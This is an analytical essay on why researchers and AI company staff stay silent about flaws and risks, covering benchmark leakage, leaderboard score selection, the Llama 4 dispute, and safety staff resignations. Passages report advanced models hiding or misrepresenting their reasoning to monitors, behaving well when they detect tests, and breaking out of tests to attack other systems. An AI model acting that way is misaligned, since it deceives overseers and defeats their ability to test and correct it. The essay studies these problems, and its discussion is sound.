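Studies that include successful missions can measure frequency better. According to Design World, the researcher Madsen examined NASA missions from 1989 to 2010 and found that near misses were better recorded when leaders emphasised safety and the significance of the project. Foam had struck the shuttle on at least seven launches before a foam strike destroyed Columbia, at a time when NASA staff reported few near misses.

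A machine learning company could collect its own figures like those in the table by recording every objection before a release, what managers did about it and whether any harm followed. Harm would be the hardest to record accurately, because the company would mistake a sound warning for a false alarm if the harm took a year to appear or nobody traced it back to the release.

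## Flawed experiments in machine learning research

Flawed machine learning experiments rarely lead to an official inquiry, but many leave a record in published papers and public leaderboards that other researchers can check for errors. Interviewers have also asked people in the field what they disclose and leave out. This evidence comes from machine learning itself, but mostly from academics and finished results. Very little of it shows what team members tell each other before they release a result.

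### What earns standing in the field

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and publish the scores in rankings called leaderboards. Record scores are so valuable that companies reportedly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to top benchmarks such as ARC-AGI, according to *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025).

Academics also need to publish quickly at major conferences such as NeurIPS. For *That's important, but*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American universities, nine of whom worked mainly in AI. An assistant professor of computer security said an obsession with counting things drives people to "publish as much as fast as possible". Another professor, who studies how people use computers, said AI researchers could start a project and have a paper written in three months.

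*The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) reports interviews with eight students and postdoctoral researchers about leaderboards for language models. Those who worked on language processing felt pressure to compare their work with the best existing scores, while those in human–computer interaction and in systems and privacy felt none. Nearly all eight distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough guide. This would be pluralistic ignorance only if they also believed that their colleagues trusted the rankings.

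Researchers get much less credit for checking a result than for producing one. If the result holds, the checker has confirmed what colleagues already believed, and if it doesn't, there may be nothing to publish. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) describes a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve fluid-flow equations. 93% of the articles claimed to beat the standard numerical methods, but 79% of those claims relied on a comparison with a weak version of those methods. McGreivy and Hakim concluded that researchers almost never publish when machine learning does worse. Error bounties and conference tracks for critiques are attempts to give checking more credit.

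### How leaked questions inflate a score

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and 200 of them have leaked into a model's training data. The model answers 60% of the 800 clean questions correctly, which makes 480, and 95% of the leaked ones, which makes 190. It gets 670 right in total, so the team reports 67%, although the model would probably get only about 60% of new questions right. In general, if a share f of the questions has leaked, and the model scores c on clean questions and m on leaked ones, the team will report

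c + f(m − c),

which here is 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.67.

Seven points is a large enough error on a leaderboard that a better model, scoring 64% without leaked questions, would rank lower. The usual margin of error doesn't reveal the problem because it covers only chance variation in which questions were on the test. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.5 points. A test ten times as long would have a smaller standard error, but the score would be just as inflated if the same share of questions had leaked.

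Finding some of the leaked questions does not help much. The table shows what the team would report after removing the ones it found.

| Leaked questions found and removed | Reported score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67.0% |
| 50 | 65.5% |
| 100 | 63.9% |
| 150 | 62.1% |
| 200 | 60.0% |

A team that finds a quarter of the leaked test examples can announce that it has cleaned the test set and that its score fell by only 1.5 points.

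The people who handle the training data, those who build on the model, and whoever ran the test could all notice the problem. Whoever ran the test could notice it by asking why the model did so well on the test and so poorly on similar material. A conference reviewer would struggle to notice it, because the paper shows only the 67% result.

Suppose these are the numbers in the launch example and the company's previous model scored 63%. If the junior researcher reports the leak, a four-point improvement becomes a three-point loss, two days before the launch and after the team lead has shown the higher score to management. If the person who ran the test reports it, they have to retract their own result, and such a late reversal can damage their reputation for ability. Either of them would also have to spend time on the search, only to end up with a lower score.

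The evidence also isn't always as conclusive as it looks. A team lead could reply that the model does better on the leaked questions because they are famous, and famous questions tend to be easy. Testing this would take another experiment before Thursday's launch, in which the researcher gives both sets of questions to an older model whose training data contained neither. If the older model does equally well on both, memorisation is a more likely explanation than easier questions.

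### How common such flaws are

Leakage occurs when information from the test data gets into a model's training, which can happen in many ways. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reports of leakage from 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They also re-examined research on predicting civil wars, where people believed that complex machine learning models vastly outperformed logistic regression, a much older and simpler statistical method. After they corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantially better. Their 2022 draft, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, adds that nobody could have caught any of those errors by reading the papers.

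By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's web page of the same name had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that this is a vast underestimate. They explain in AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* that in many fields, people who look systematically for leakage find it in most of the studies they sample. The rates vary among the reviews in the 2022 draft. One found pitfalls in all 62 radiology papers it covered, and another found them in 27 of 71 medical papers.

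These figures bear only indirectly on the claim about boldness. Most of the affected papers are by scientists who use machine learning to study something else, and Kapoor and Narayanan deliberately excluded research that develops machine learning methods. A radiologist who lets test data into training may not know that it is a mistake. The counts also cannot show whether any of the researchers knew about the flaw and kept quiet.

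*To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker to examine 2,500 papers from the major conferences NeurIPS and ICLR and the journal TMLR. The checker found an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. For NeurIPS papers, the average rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The most common mistakes were in mathematics and formulas. A wrong formula often does nothing for the authors' standing, so these errors seem more likely to come from haste than from a wish to impress.

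### Choosing the best of many scores

Researchers can also inflate a score without a leak, by measuring many times and publishing the best result. The main dispute over this practice concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by LMArena. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical method then converts millions of these votes into a rating for each model.

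Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about two million of these contests. They found that companies could enter several private versions of a model at once and publish the rating of only one. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Google tested ten, and no academic laboratory tested any.

A model's LMArena rating depends partly on luck. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names, without telling LMArena, and the copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models ranked between the two copies. When the researchers entered two different versions of a model, the ratings were 38 points apart, with nine models in between.

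The margins of error on the identical copies were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the better of two identical copies will score 6 points too high on average, the best of ten 15 points too high, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference between them was only noise. That is correct, but it does not answer the objection, because a company that can choose which rating to publish benefits from noise. LMArena's better argument is that it keeps collecting votes after a model's release, which reduces the advantage from a lucky rating. It estimates the remaining advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero. It also points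 out that a simulation by Singh and colleagues, which suggested gains of up to 100 points, used an arbitrary figure for how much the versions varied. The simulation is weak evidence, and Singh and colleagues summarise it inconsistently, giving a gain of 100 points from ten versions in one place and 50 points from twenty in another.

LMArena adds that its policy on testing unreleased models has been public since March 2024, that any company may use it, and that helping developers find their best model is a good thing. Testing does help them do this if the versions really differ. But the programmer Willison objects that when companies can quietly drop the lower scores, outsiders learn less about how good those companies are at building models. Companies also announce their ranking at launch, when new votes have had the least time to correct for luck. LMArena has since said that if a developer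 tested more than ten versions in parallel, it will label the rating provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several researchers at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, worked on *The Leaderboard Illusion*, and LMArena is defending its own product. Neither side's evidence shows whether anyone at Meta or Google thought the practice was misleading, and engineers who regard it as normal product testing would have no concern to withhold.

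### Meta's Llama 4 scores

When Meta released Llama 4, it advertised a second-place Chatbot Arena rating of 1,417 for a model called Maverick. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), outside researchers found in the fine print that the rated version was an "experimental chat version", which Meta had tuned for conversation and the public could not download. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. The public version later entered the leaderboard in 32nd place, according to a social media post quoted in TechEDT's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

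Meta's spokesperson replied that the company experiments "with all types of custom variants" and had now released its open version for developers to adapt. The Verge notes that Meta had not explicitly broken LMArena's rules.

Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* translates a more serious accusation, posted anonymously on a Chinese website. The writer, supposedly a Meta employee who then resigned, alleged that company leaders had suggested mixing benchmark test questions into the later stages of training to make the results look acceptable. Nobody has verified the post. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets and attributed the model's uneven quality to software that still needed stabilising.

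In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His account supports the complaint about special versions, but not the accusation about test questions. The Decoder reports that LeCun was leaving to start his own company, so he had less reason than before to protect Meta.

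LeCun also said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was "really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. If so, the team lost standing for inflating the scores once outsiders had exposed it. The episode is hard to use as evidence for the claim about boldness because there is no reliable account of the weeks before the release. Some team members may have objected, or all of them may have thought a footnote was disclosure enough. The company had also repeatedly postponed the launch because the model fell short of its expectations, so commercial pressure alone could explain the choice of scores.

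### What researchers say about admitting limitations

Interviews better reveal what researchers knew but left out. For *REAL ML* (2022), Smith, Amershi and colleagues interviewed 20 machine learning researchers about the limitations of their own papers, meaning anything about how they did the work that might undermine its conclusions. The team also interviewed six experts from neighbouring fields and later surveyed four more machine learning researchers.

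More than half of the participants mentioned a fear that admitting limitations would get a paper rejected. One tried to disclose only a few of the limitations they knew about, to avoid giving reviewers "fuel". Another usually listed only three or four. A third had left out limitations that might matter to society because other papers did not mention that kind of limitation. A fourth said that people overstate how widely their results apply because reviewers value general results.

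These researchers were silent in the strict sense, but they feared an anonymous reviewer who could reject their work. Their motive was closer to fear of a penalty than to admiration for bold colleagues.

Two of the junior researchers said their advisers had told them that they listed too many limitations, which is closer to the claim. Students usually admire and learn from their advisers, so this may be how newcomers learn how certain a successful researcher should sound. But advisers also control students' careers, and these advisers may just have been passing on sound advice about reviewers. Some students do list too many limitations, and a few of the junior researchers said they tended to overemphasise them because they lacked confidence.

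*CoCoReviewBench* (2026) reproduces NeurIPS-style reviewing instructions, which say that authors "should be rewarded rather than punished" for being open about limitations. Smith and colleagues did not measure whether reviewers follow such instructions, so the fear of being punished for openness could be as exaggerated as the fear Fetterman and Sassenberg found among scientists imagining a failed replication. Smith and colleagues' participants also volunteered through social media for a study of limitations, so they were probably more willing than most to discuss the subject.

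Some conferences have since made disclosure compulsory. *What Limits Us?* (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues, 2026) examined papers from ACL and EMNLP, two large language-processing conferences that began requiring a limitations section in 2022 and 2023. Of the 15,944 papers accepted under the rule up to 2025, only 95 (0.6%) lacked a separate limitations section, and 50 of those discussed limitations elsewhere. All 3,214 papers at EMNLP 2025 had one.

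Nearly everyone will write about limitations if publication requires it. Such a rule also removes the awkwardness of being the only author who admits flaws. But authors can satisfy it by admitting only harmless limitations, and someone who usually stopped at three or four could comply without mentioning the fifth. Authors also cannot disclose a data leak they have not found.

### Harms that nobody looked for

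Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists about harm to society, such as misuse of a new tool, rather than mistakes in experiments. All 20 said researchers should think about such consequences, and 18 recalled unintended consequences of their own work. None regularly looked for them in advance as part of their research. Ten said they did not spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none.

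Their reasons varied. Many had no method for predicting harm and little experience of doing so. Several relied on ethics boards, which in the United States review how a study treats its participants but not its later effects on society. Others thought that their good intentions made harm unlikely, or that nobody would use an academic prototype. Many also mentioned haste repeatedly. An assistant professor of machine learning described thinking "I don't want to stop" to consider consequences, and wanting to carry on and get the results.

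That remark comes close to describing a boldness norm, but the professor was explaining why the concern never arose. A team in which everyone felt safe to speak would still miss the danger. Preventing this kind of ignorance would take time and training.

Two participants discovered harmful consequences of their work only after publication. They felt obliged to disclose them, even though they thought it might hurt their careers. Neither could do so, because updating the published paper would have required retracting it or adding substantial new research. Another participant's adviser had turned down a research idea because people might misuse it, which shows that respected senior researchers can also teach caution.

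### Separating prestige from other causes

None of these studies isolates the effect of prestige. The surveys of leakage count flaws but don't record who knew about them. Smith and colleagues' participants mostly feared reviewers, while Do and colleagues' participants lacked time, methods or a sense of responsibility. Researchers probably hurry to publish partly because publications bring respect, but publications also bring jobs and funding, which researchers would need even if they didn't care about being admired.

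Even a clear tendency for errors to favor the researchers who made them would not prove that anyone had kept quiet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 experiments each contain a mistake, which raises the score in ten of them and lowers it in the other ten. The team looks for bugs when a score is disappointing but starts writing the paper when it is good, so it finds eight of the mistakes that lowered scores and only two of those that raised them. Eight of the ten undetected mistakes then raise scores, even though everyone reported every mistake they noticed.

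An experiment could test whether an admired colleague's certainty discourages researchers from disclosing flaws. Researchers would give several teams the same flawed result, privately tell one member of each team about the flaw, and allow enough time to check it. No team would submit anything to a conference. An admired senior member would sound certain about the result in half the teams, and the same person would express some doubt in the other half. If fewer of the informed members spoke up when the senior member sounded certain, ignorance, haste and reviewers could not explain the difference.

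A simpler check would be to ask researchers which limitations they left out of their last paper and whether they had mentioned them to their own team. Researchers who had told their team were probably worried about reviewers. A boldness norm would be a more plausible explanation for those who had also said nothing to colleagues with no say over publication.

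## Dangerous capabilities: what AI company staff report, and other reasons for silence

Other researchers can recheck a published result, but they can test an unreleased model only if the company gives them access, so most of what outsiders know about how staff handle dangerous capabilities comes from the staff themselves. Statements by named employees and decisions that a company has announced are the strongest evidence, because other people can check or contradict them. Accounts from unnamed staff are weaker, since readers depend on whoever chose the quotations. A survey by a commercial agency is the weakest, although its questions address most directly whether AI workers have kept quiet.

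### A survey of AI workers

Movchan Agency surveyed people who build AI and published the results on its own blog in October 2026. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% had kept a safety, capability or accuracy concern to themselves in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear that the industry would blacklist them, and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity in the company.

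The last two figures are percentages of people, so the same person may have mentioned both fears. If the agency asked only the 82% who had stayed quiet, the figures come to about 34% and 33% of everyone surveyed. The gap between them is too small to show which fear is more common.

The weight the 82% deserves depends on how many people answered and, even more, on how the agency found them. Suppose 60% of AI workers had stayed quiet and were three times as likely as the others to fill in a survey about it. About 82% of respondents would then report having stayed quiet, however many people took part. An agency also gains publicity from a striking number.

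Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't make AI companies unusual. When Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 people in other industries, 34 (85%) had felt unable to raise an important issue. The agency's question was also broad. Nearly a quarter of the AI workers thought their company overstated what its AI could do, so some may have kept quiet about a model that was worse than advertised rather than dangerous.

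The question also specified a motive, so people who said nothing because they thought nobody would listen had no reason to answer yes. The survey therefore can't show whether more people stay silent because speaking up seems futile than because of the professional risk. Neither of the two fears, being blacklisted and losing shares, closely matches the fear of losing prestige. Blacklisting threatens a researcher's livelihood, whereas a researcher can lose colleagues' admiration and remain employable. The two may go together if a reputation for being difficult makes it harder to find another job. Fear of losing shares has less to do with admiration.

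### What staff told Gladstone in private

Employees of Gladstone AI, which wrote a report on AI risks for the US State Department, spoke with more than 200 experts, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, describes what some of them said in private. One worried that their company had a "lax approach to safety", in the report's words, because it did not want to slow down. Another thought their company had too few measures in place to contain the highly capable model it expected to build soon.

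The Gladstone report also cites an expert with direct knowledge of one company, who judged that the company was gaming its safety tests. A company can do this by adjusting a model to pass questions known in advance, which may teach the model to hide a dangerous behaviour without removing it. The report adds that a test can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot confirm that a model has none. The junior researcher in the launch example has the same problem with the test that was cut short.

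Many of these people feared that they would lose their influence over later decisions if they went public, according to Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive. This is the part of the interviews closest to the claim about prestige, since standing brings influence. A researcher may want to keep that influence for its own sake, but may also want to use it to make the company safer.

That second motive can postpone a warning indefinitely. Suppose a researcher thinks that going public has a 10% chance of stopping a dangerous release but would end their influence. By staying and arguing in private, they expect a 3% chance of stopping each of the next five releases, or about a 14% chance of stopping at least one, so staying looks better. If they repeat the calculation after each release and get the same answer, they will never go public, even though the calculation may be right every time.

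The interviews are good evidence that some staff had serious concerns they would not voice publicly, but poor evidence of how many did, because Gladstone chose which remarks to publish and was arguing for government action. They also date from early 2024, before the current models and many of the companies' current rules.

### Why people say they left

People who resign can give their names, and the company can answer them. In an October 2026 essay for *The Atlantic*, David Robinson explained why he had left OpenAI, where he had led transparency work on the safety team. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) adds that he led the drafting of OpenAI's current rules for handling severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. He therefore knew the official procedures as well as almost anyone.

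Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He argued that failures are inevitable and that their stakes grow as models become more capable. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his complaint that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep a single human mistake from causing a disaster.

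OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures could reduce the harm from a mistake, but they don't show whether staff have enough time to find one before a launch.

David Robinson, a former safety lead at OpenAI, told National Public Radio that the "culture is broken" there (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). A culture of working at speed resembles one that admires boldness, but a company can hurry because of deadlines or competitors even if nobody there admires the people who move fastest. Robinson described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices". His complaint is about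 speed and care, and it would stand even if everyone at OpenAI felt free to voice doubts.

Earlier leavers also complained mostly about priorities. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on keeping future AI systems under human control, resigned in May 2024 after a long disagreement with its leaders over priorities (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*), so he had evidently told them what was wrong. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026, wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. Those pressures could have come from admired colleagues or equally from a deadline.

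Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI's governance team in April 2024, came closer to saying that staff lost standing. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, quotes him as saying that people focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable work as well as humans, were "increasingly marginalized". He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and considered rigorous debate about risks crucial. People who lose influence because of the subject they work on do lose standing, but Kokotajlo didn't say that anyone lost it by raising a particular warning. A company may sideline a whole department because its commercial priorities have changed, without thinking less of anyone in it.

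### Arguments inside OpenAI and Anthropic

The most recent report from inside the companies is *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article that draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Mills reports that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful models. Some insiders think researchers will find a way to control such models, while others want the companies to stop training new ones. Staff also fear that executives will choose profit over safety, and several say executives have lost touch with how severe the risks are.

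OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed training a recent model to allow more security work.

The people who spoke to Mills wanted anonymity in print, but they spoke up at work. They described colleagues arguing over whether to release models, and even whether to train them. Their accounts fit the fourth link of the claim (decision-makers discount the warnings they receive) better than the second (people hide their doubts). However, journalists mostly hear from people who are willing to talk, and a researcher too worried about their image to question a result in a meeting probably wouldn't talk to Axios either.

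Some of what Mills reports would make specific warnings harder to give. Researchers said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, a worried researcher may have a strong suspicion but no logs to support it. In the decision rule, q, the researcher's estimate that the problem is real, then stays low even when the danger may be high. A team that expects solid data before anyone speaks will hear little about such a model.

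The table separates complaints about standing from complaints about speed and strategy. By this measure, prestige has little direct support.

| Source | Main complaint | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Gladstone's interviewees | Weak safety and security; going public would cost influence | Speed, and partly standing |
| Leike | Products came before safety | Strategy |
| Kokotajlo | Safety staff lost influence as the company became more commercial | Strategy, and partly standing |
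| Robinson | Too many launches and too little care | Speed |
| Staff who spoke to Mills | Executives may choose profit over safety | Strategy |

People may not recognise that prestige keeps them silent, as Detert and Edmondson's work on unexamined beliefs suggests. Someone who resigns over safety also has a reason to describe a disagreement of principle rather than say they were afraid of looking timid. The lack of complaints about standing is therefore only weak evidence against the claim that prestige suppresses disclosure, but the claim still needs support from the pattern of silence, such as who stays quiet and in front of whom.

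### What each explanation predicts

Five other explanations compete with prestige. Each predicts silence in a different place and a different way of ending it.

| Explanation | Where people keep quiet | Would anonymity end it? | What else might end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige | Inside the team, especially before admired colleagues | Largely | Admired colleagues voicing their own doubts |
| Equity and exit terms | Wherever the employer may hear | Largely | Shares that the company cannot take back |
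| Confidentiality and dismissal | Mainly outside the company | Partly | Permission to disclose |
| Futility | Wherever nobody seems likely to act | No | Visible action on earlier warnings |
| Competition | Nowhere in particular, since managers hear the warning and go ahead | No | A slowdown that binds rivals too |
| Honest disagreement | Nowhere, since quiet people have no concern to withhold | No | New evidence about the danger |

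Anonymity is a useful test because it lowers the expected penalty (C in the decision rule) without making anyone more likely to listen. A researcher who puts the expected good from speaking at 30 and the penalty at 40 would stay silent, but would speak through an anonymous form that cuts the penalty to 5. A colleague who puts the expected good at 3, because they think nobody will listen, would stay silent even with the form.

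The test can't separate fear of losing prestige from fear of losing shares or a job, because anonymity reduces the penalty for speaking up in all three cases. People who stay silent on an anonymous form may also still be protecting their prestige, since the team lead may guess who reported a log file that only five people have seen. Managers may also give less weight to a warning without a name, which gives staff another reason not to report.

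### Shares and exit terms

AI companies often pay staff partly in shares that vest, or are earned gradually, over several years. A researcher due to receive $4 million of shares in equal yearly amounts over four years would lose $3 million if dismissed after the first year. If asking an awkward question in a meeting at that point raises the chance of dismissal by one percentage point, the expected cost to the researcher is $30,000, even if every colleague admires them for asking it.

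The cost also grows with the company's value. By September 2026 Anthropic was reportedly aiming for a stock market listing that could value it at nearly $2 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Rising share prices could therefore make staff quieter even if the company's culture had not changed. The fear of losing shares should fade once employees have earned and sold them, but the fear of losing colleagues' respect should not.

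OpenAI's former exit terms gave departing employees another reason to stay silent. Until May 2024, the company asked them to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and its documents let it cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. After journalists revealed the terms, OpenAI said it would not take back such shares and released most former employees from the agreement. Terms like these explain why former employees say nothing in public. The Movchan survey asked about silence in internal meetings, which these terms don't explain because questioning a colleague's test doesn't breach an exit agreement.

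In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. They asked AI companies to drop bans on criticism, let staff report risks anonymously and not retaliate. Company reporting policies and whistleblower laws have changed since. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI all withheld their names, while most of those who had left gave theirs. That pattern fits fear of an employer better than fear of losing admiration, because people who leave can still lose the admiration of others in their field, but with so few signatories the evidence is weak.

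Some readers suspect that money explains the timing of public resignations. 爱范儿 reports that one commenter on Robinson's essay mockingly asked everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they held and how many they had sold. Such disclosures would help test the explanation. If money keeps people quiet, those who have already sold their shares should speak out more often than equally worried colleagues who have not.

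### Secrecy and dismissal

A company has good reasons to keep some technical information secret, and a duty of confidentiality would keep staff quiet, mainly with outsiders, even if nobody cared about prestige. This explanation fits well with Mills's report, in which people argued at work and spoke to a journalist anonymously, and with the private interviews with Gladstone.

Dismissals can also silence other staff. According to 爱范儿, OpenAI said in early October 2026 that it had parted ways with three employees for mishandling sensitive information outside its procedures, and an earlier *Wall Street Journal* report had described them as alignment or safety researchers. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, replied that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but that it mattered a great deal what kind of information the three had mishandled.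 Colleagues who don't know exactly what the three did can't tell how close they are to breaking the rules themselves. Their safest response is to avoid sharing anything that might come close, including concerns that the policy allows.

OpenAI fired the safety executive Ryan Beiermeister in January 2026 over alleged sexual discrimination, an allegation Beiermeister denies. Tech Brew notes that Beiermeister had earlier opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation. The dismissal may have had nothing to do with those objections, and outsiders cannot settle the question. But an employee deciding whether to oppose the next product will hear about both and respond to what the dismissal seems to mean.

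### Futility

Someone who has given up stays silent because they expect speaking up to achieve too little, whether or not anyone would think less of them for it. Kokotajlo said that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained by August 2024. He attributed the decline to people "individually giving up" rather than to any coordination. Mills's sources believe that executives are out of touch, and that belief could also keep people silent.

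The futility explanation predicts that people will take their concerns to someone who might act. Staff who feel ignored at work and then write for a newspaper fit that prediction. Prestige doesn't explain their choice nearly as well, because people who publicly attack a former employer are likely to lose friends there. The futility explanation also predicts that staff will speak up more often after a company visibly acts on a warning, even if the same bold people remain in charge.

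Departures also make later silence more likely, as the dismissals at OceanGate did. Fewer people remain to report a danger, and those who resign in protest are probably among the more outspoken.

### Competition between companies

Competition explains how a company can hear a warning, believe it and still go ahead. Suppose its managers think their new model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. They also expect that if they wait, a rival will launch first with a model they think has a 3% chance. They can accept the warning and still conclude that launching reduces the danger. If the rival's managers also expect to be beaten to launch by a less safe model, they will reach the same conclusion.

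Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. As Nolan reports, he wrote that staff at Anthropic understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would act as responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in October 2024, wrote that AI companies have private interests that differ from society's. According to Fortune (2024), he added that the companies can't easily make credible promises about safety or check each other's, which gives them a further reason to cut corners.

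On this account, the failure comes after disclosure. Encouraging junior researchers to speak up would not help much if their managers already agree with them. A norm of boldness could still make things worse, because managers who admire speed may be quick to believe that a rival is about to launch.

### Honest disagreement

Many quiet researchers may not be worried. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which suggests that most are not concerned that AI threatens humanity's survival. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. These results need not conflict, because a person can want to slow down over misuse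 or lost jobs without fearing extinction, and opinion may have shifted between the surveys. Together, the surveys suggest that AI researchers disagree a good deal.

That disagreement makes silence hard to interpret. Suppose half the members of a team have a concern about a model, and half of those speak up. Three-quarters of the team stay quiet, but two-thirds of the quiet members have no concern to disclose, so a manager who assumed that every quiet member was intimidated would be wrong about most of them.

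Public criticism isn't representative either. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recalls that the vast majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit in November 2023 unless Sam Altman returned as chief executive, and that most seemed content after he did. Many no doubt admired Altman. They also held shares that could have lost much of their value if the company collapsed, and some may have thought the board had made a mistake.

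Prestige can also change what people believe, which is harder to detect than silence. Kokotajlo told Goldman that what counts as a reasonable view at a company depends on what the majority thinks and on people's incentives. A newcomer who copies an admired colleague's confidence may come to share it sincerely. An anonymous survey would then find no hidden doubt, but the team would disclose fewer risks than when the newcomer was still worried.

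### Staff who spoke openly

Serving employees have warned openly about AI risks, which is a serious problem for any simple version of the claim that prestige for boldness suppresses disclosure. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. When Coxon resigned two months later, two serving Anthropic researchers publicly supported parts of Coxon's account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team, wrote that developers have no reliable way to make AI systems do what people intend.

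OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam warned in September 2026 that models increasingly recognise when people are watching them, which makes it harder to test how they really behave, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026).

These people clearly do not believe that a public warning will ruin them. But signing a letter with 1,300 signatures is much safer than objecting alone, because a company can't easily punish or look down on so many people at once. The letter was also partly promotive voice, since it addressed the whole industry and proposed tools. Signing it did not require telling a team lead that a model about to be released had an unfinished test, so a researcher could sign and still say nothing about a problem in a log file.

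A general warning carries even less risk for an employee when it repeats the chief executive's public position, whatever the executive's motives. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have both supported slowing the development of AI. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) raises the question of what company leaders gain from such warnings, since they also want to shape how governments control the technology.

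Marks also wrote that at AI companies "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If that is right, newcomers who copy the most successful people will learn to worry, which is the opposite of what the claim about boldness implies. Senior people may also worry more because they know more, or say so more often because they risk less by doing so. In such a company, prestige might instead discourage people from reporting errors in alarming results, since in Prendergast and Stole's model an alarming estimate can be as bold as a reassuring one. A junior researcher who found a bug in an experiment showing that a model was dangerous might hesitate to tell an admired safety expert that the result was wrong.

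### When OpenAI held back a model

Constantin reports that OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests. Robinson accused OpenAI of sprinting between launches that same week. The decision to shelve the launch is the clearest case of decision-makers acting on bad news.

The decision counts against the view that OpenAI's leaders always discount warnings, and against the view that competition forces every company to launch whatever it has. But one case can't show how often the leaders listen, and this one came soon after incidents in which models broke out of tests and attacked other companies' systems, which made a bad launch look especially damaging.

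It shows less about whether staff speak up, because the people who tested the model were doing their jobs when they reported the results. Nobody had to interrupt a meeting or contradict an admired colleague unasked. The junior researcher in the launch example found out by chance that a test had been cut short, after someone had already written "no dangerous capability found" in the summary. Managers who would shelve a model for failing a test can't do so if the test ended too early to reveal the failure.

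## Leaders' invitations and speaking-up training

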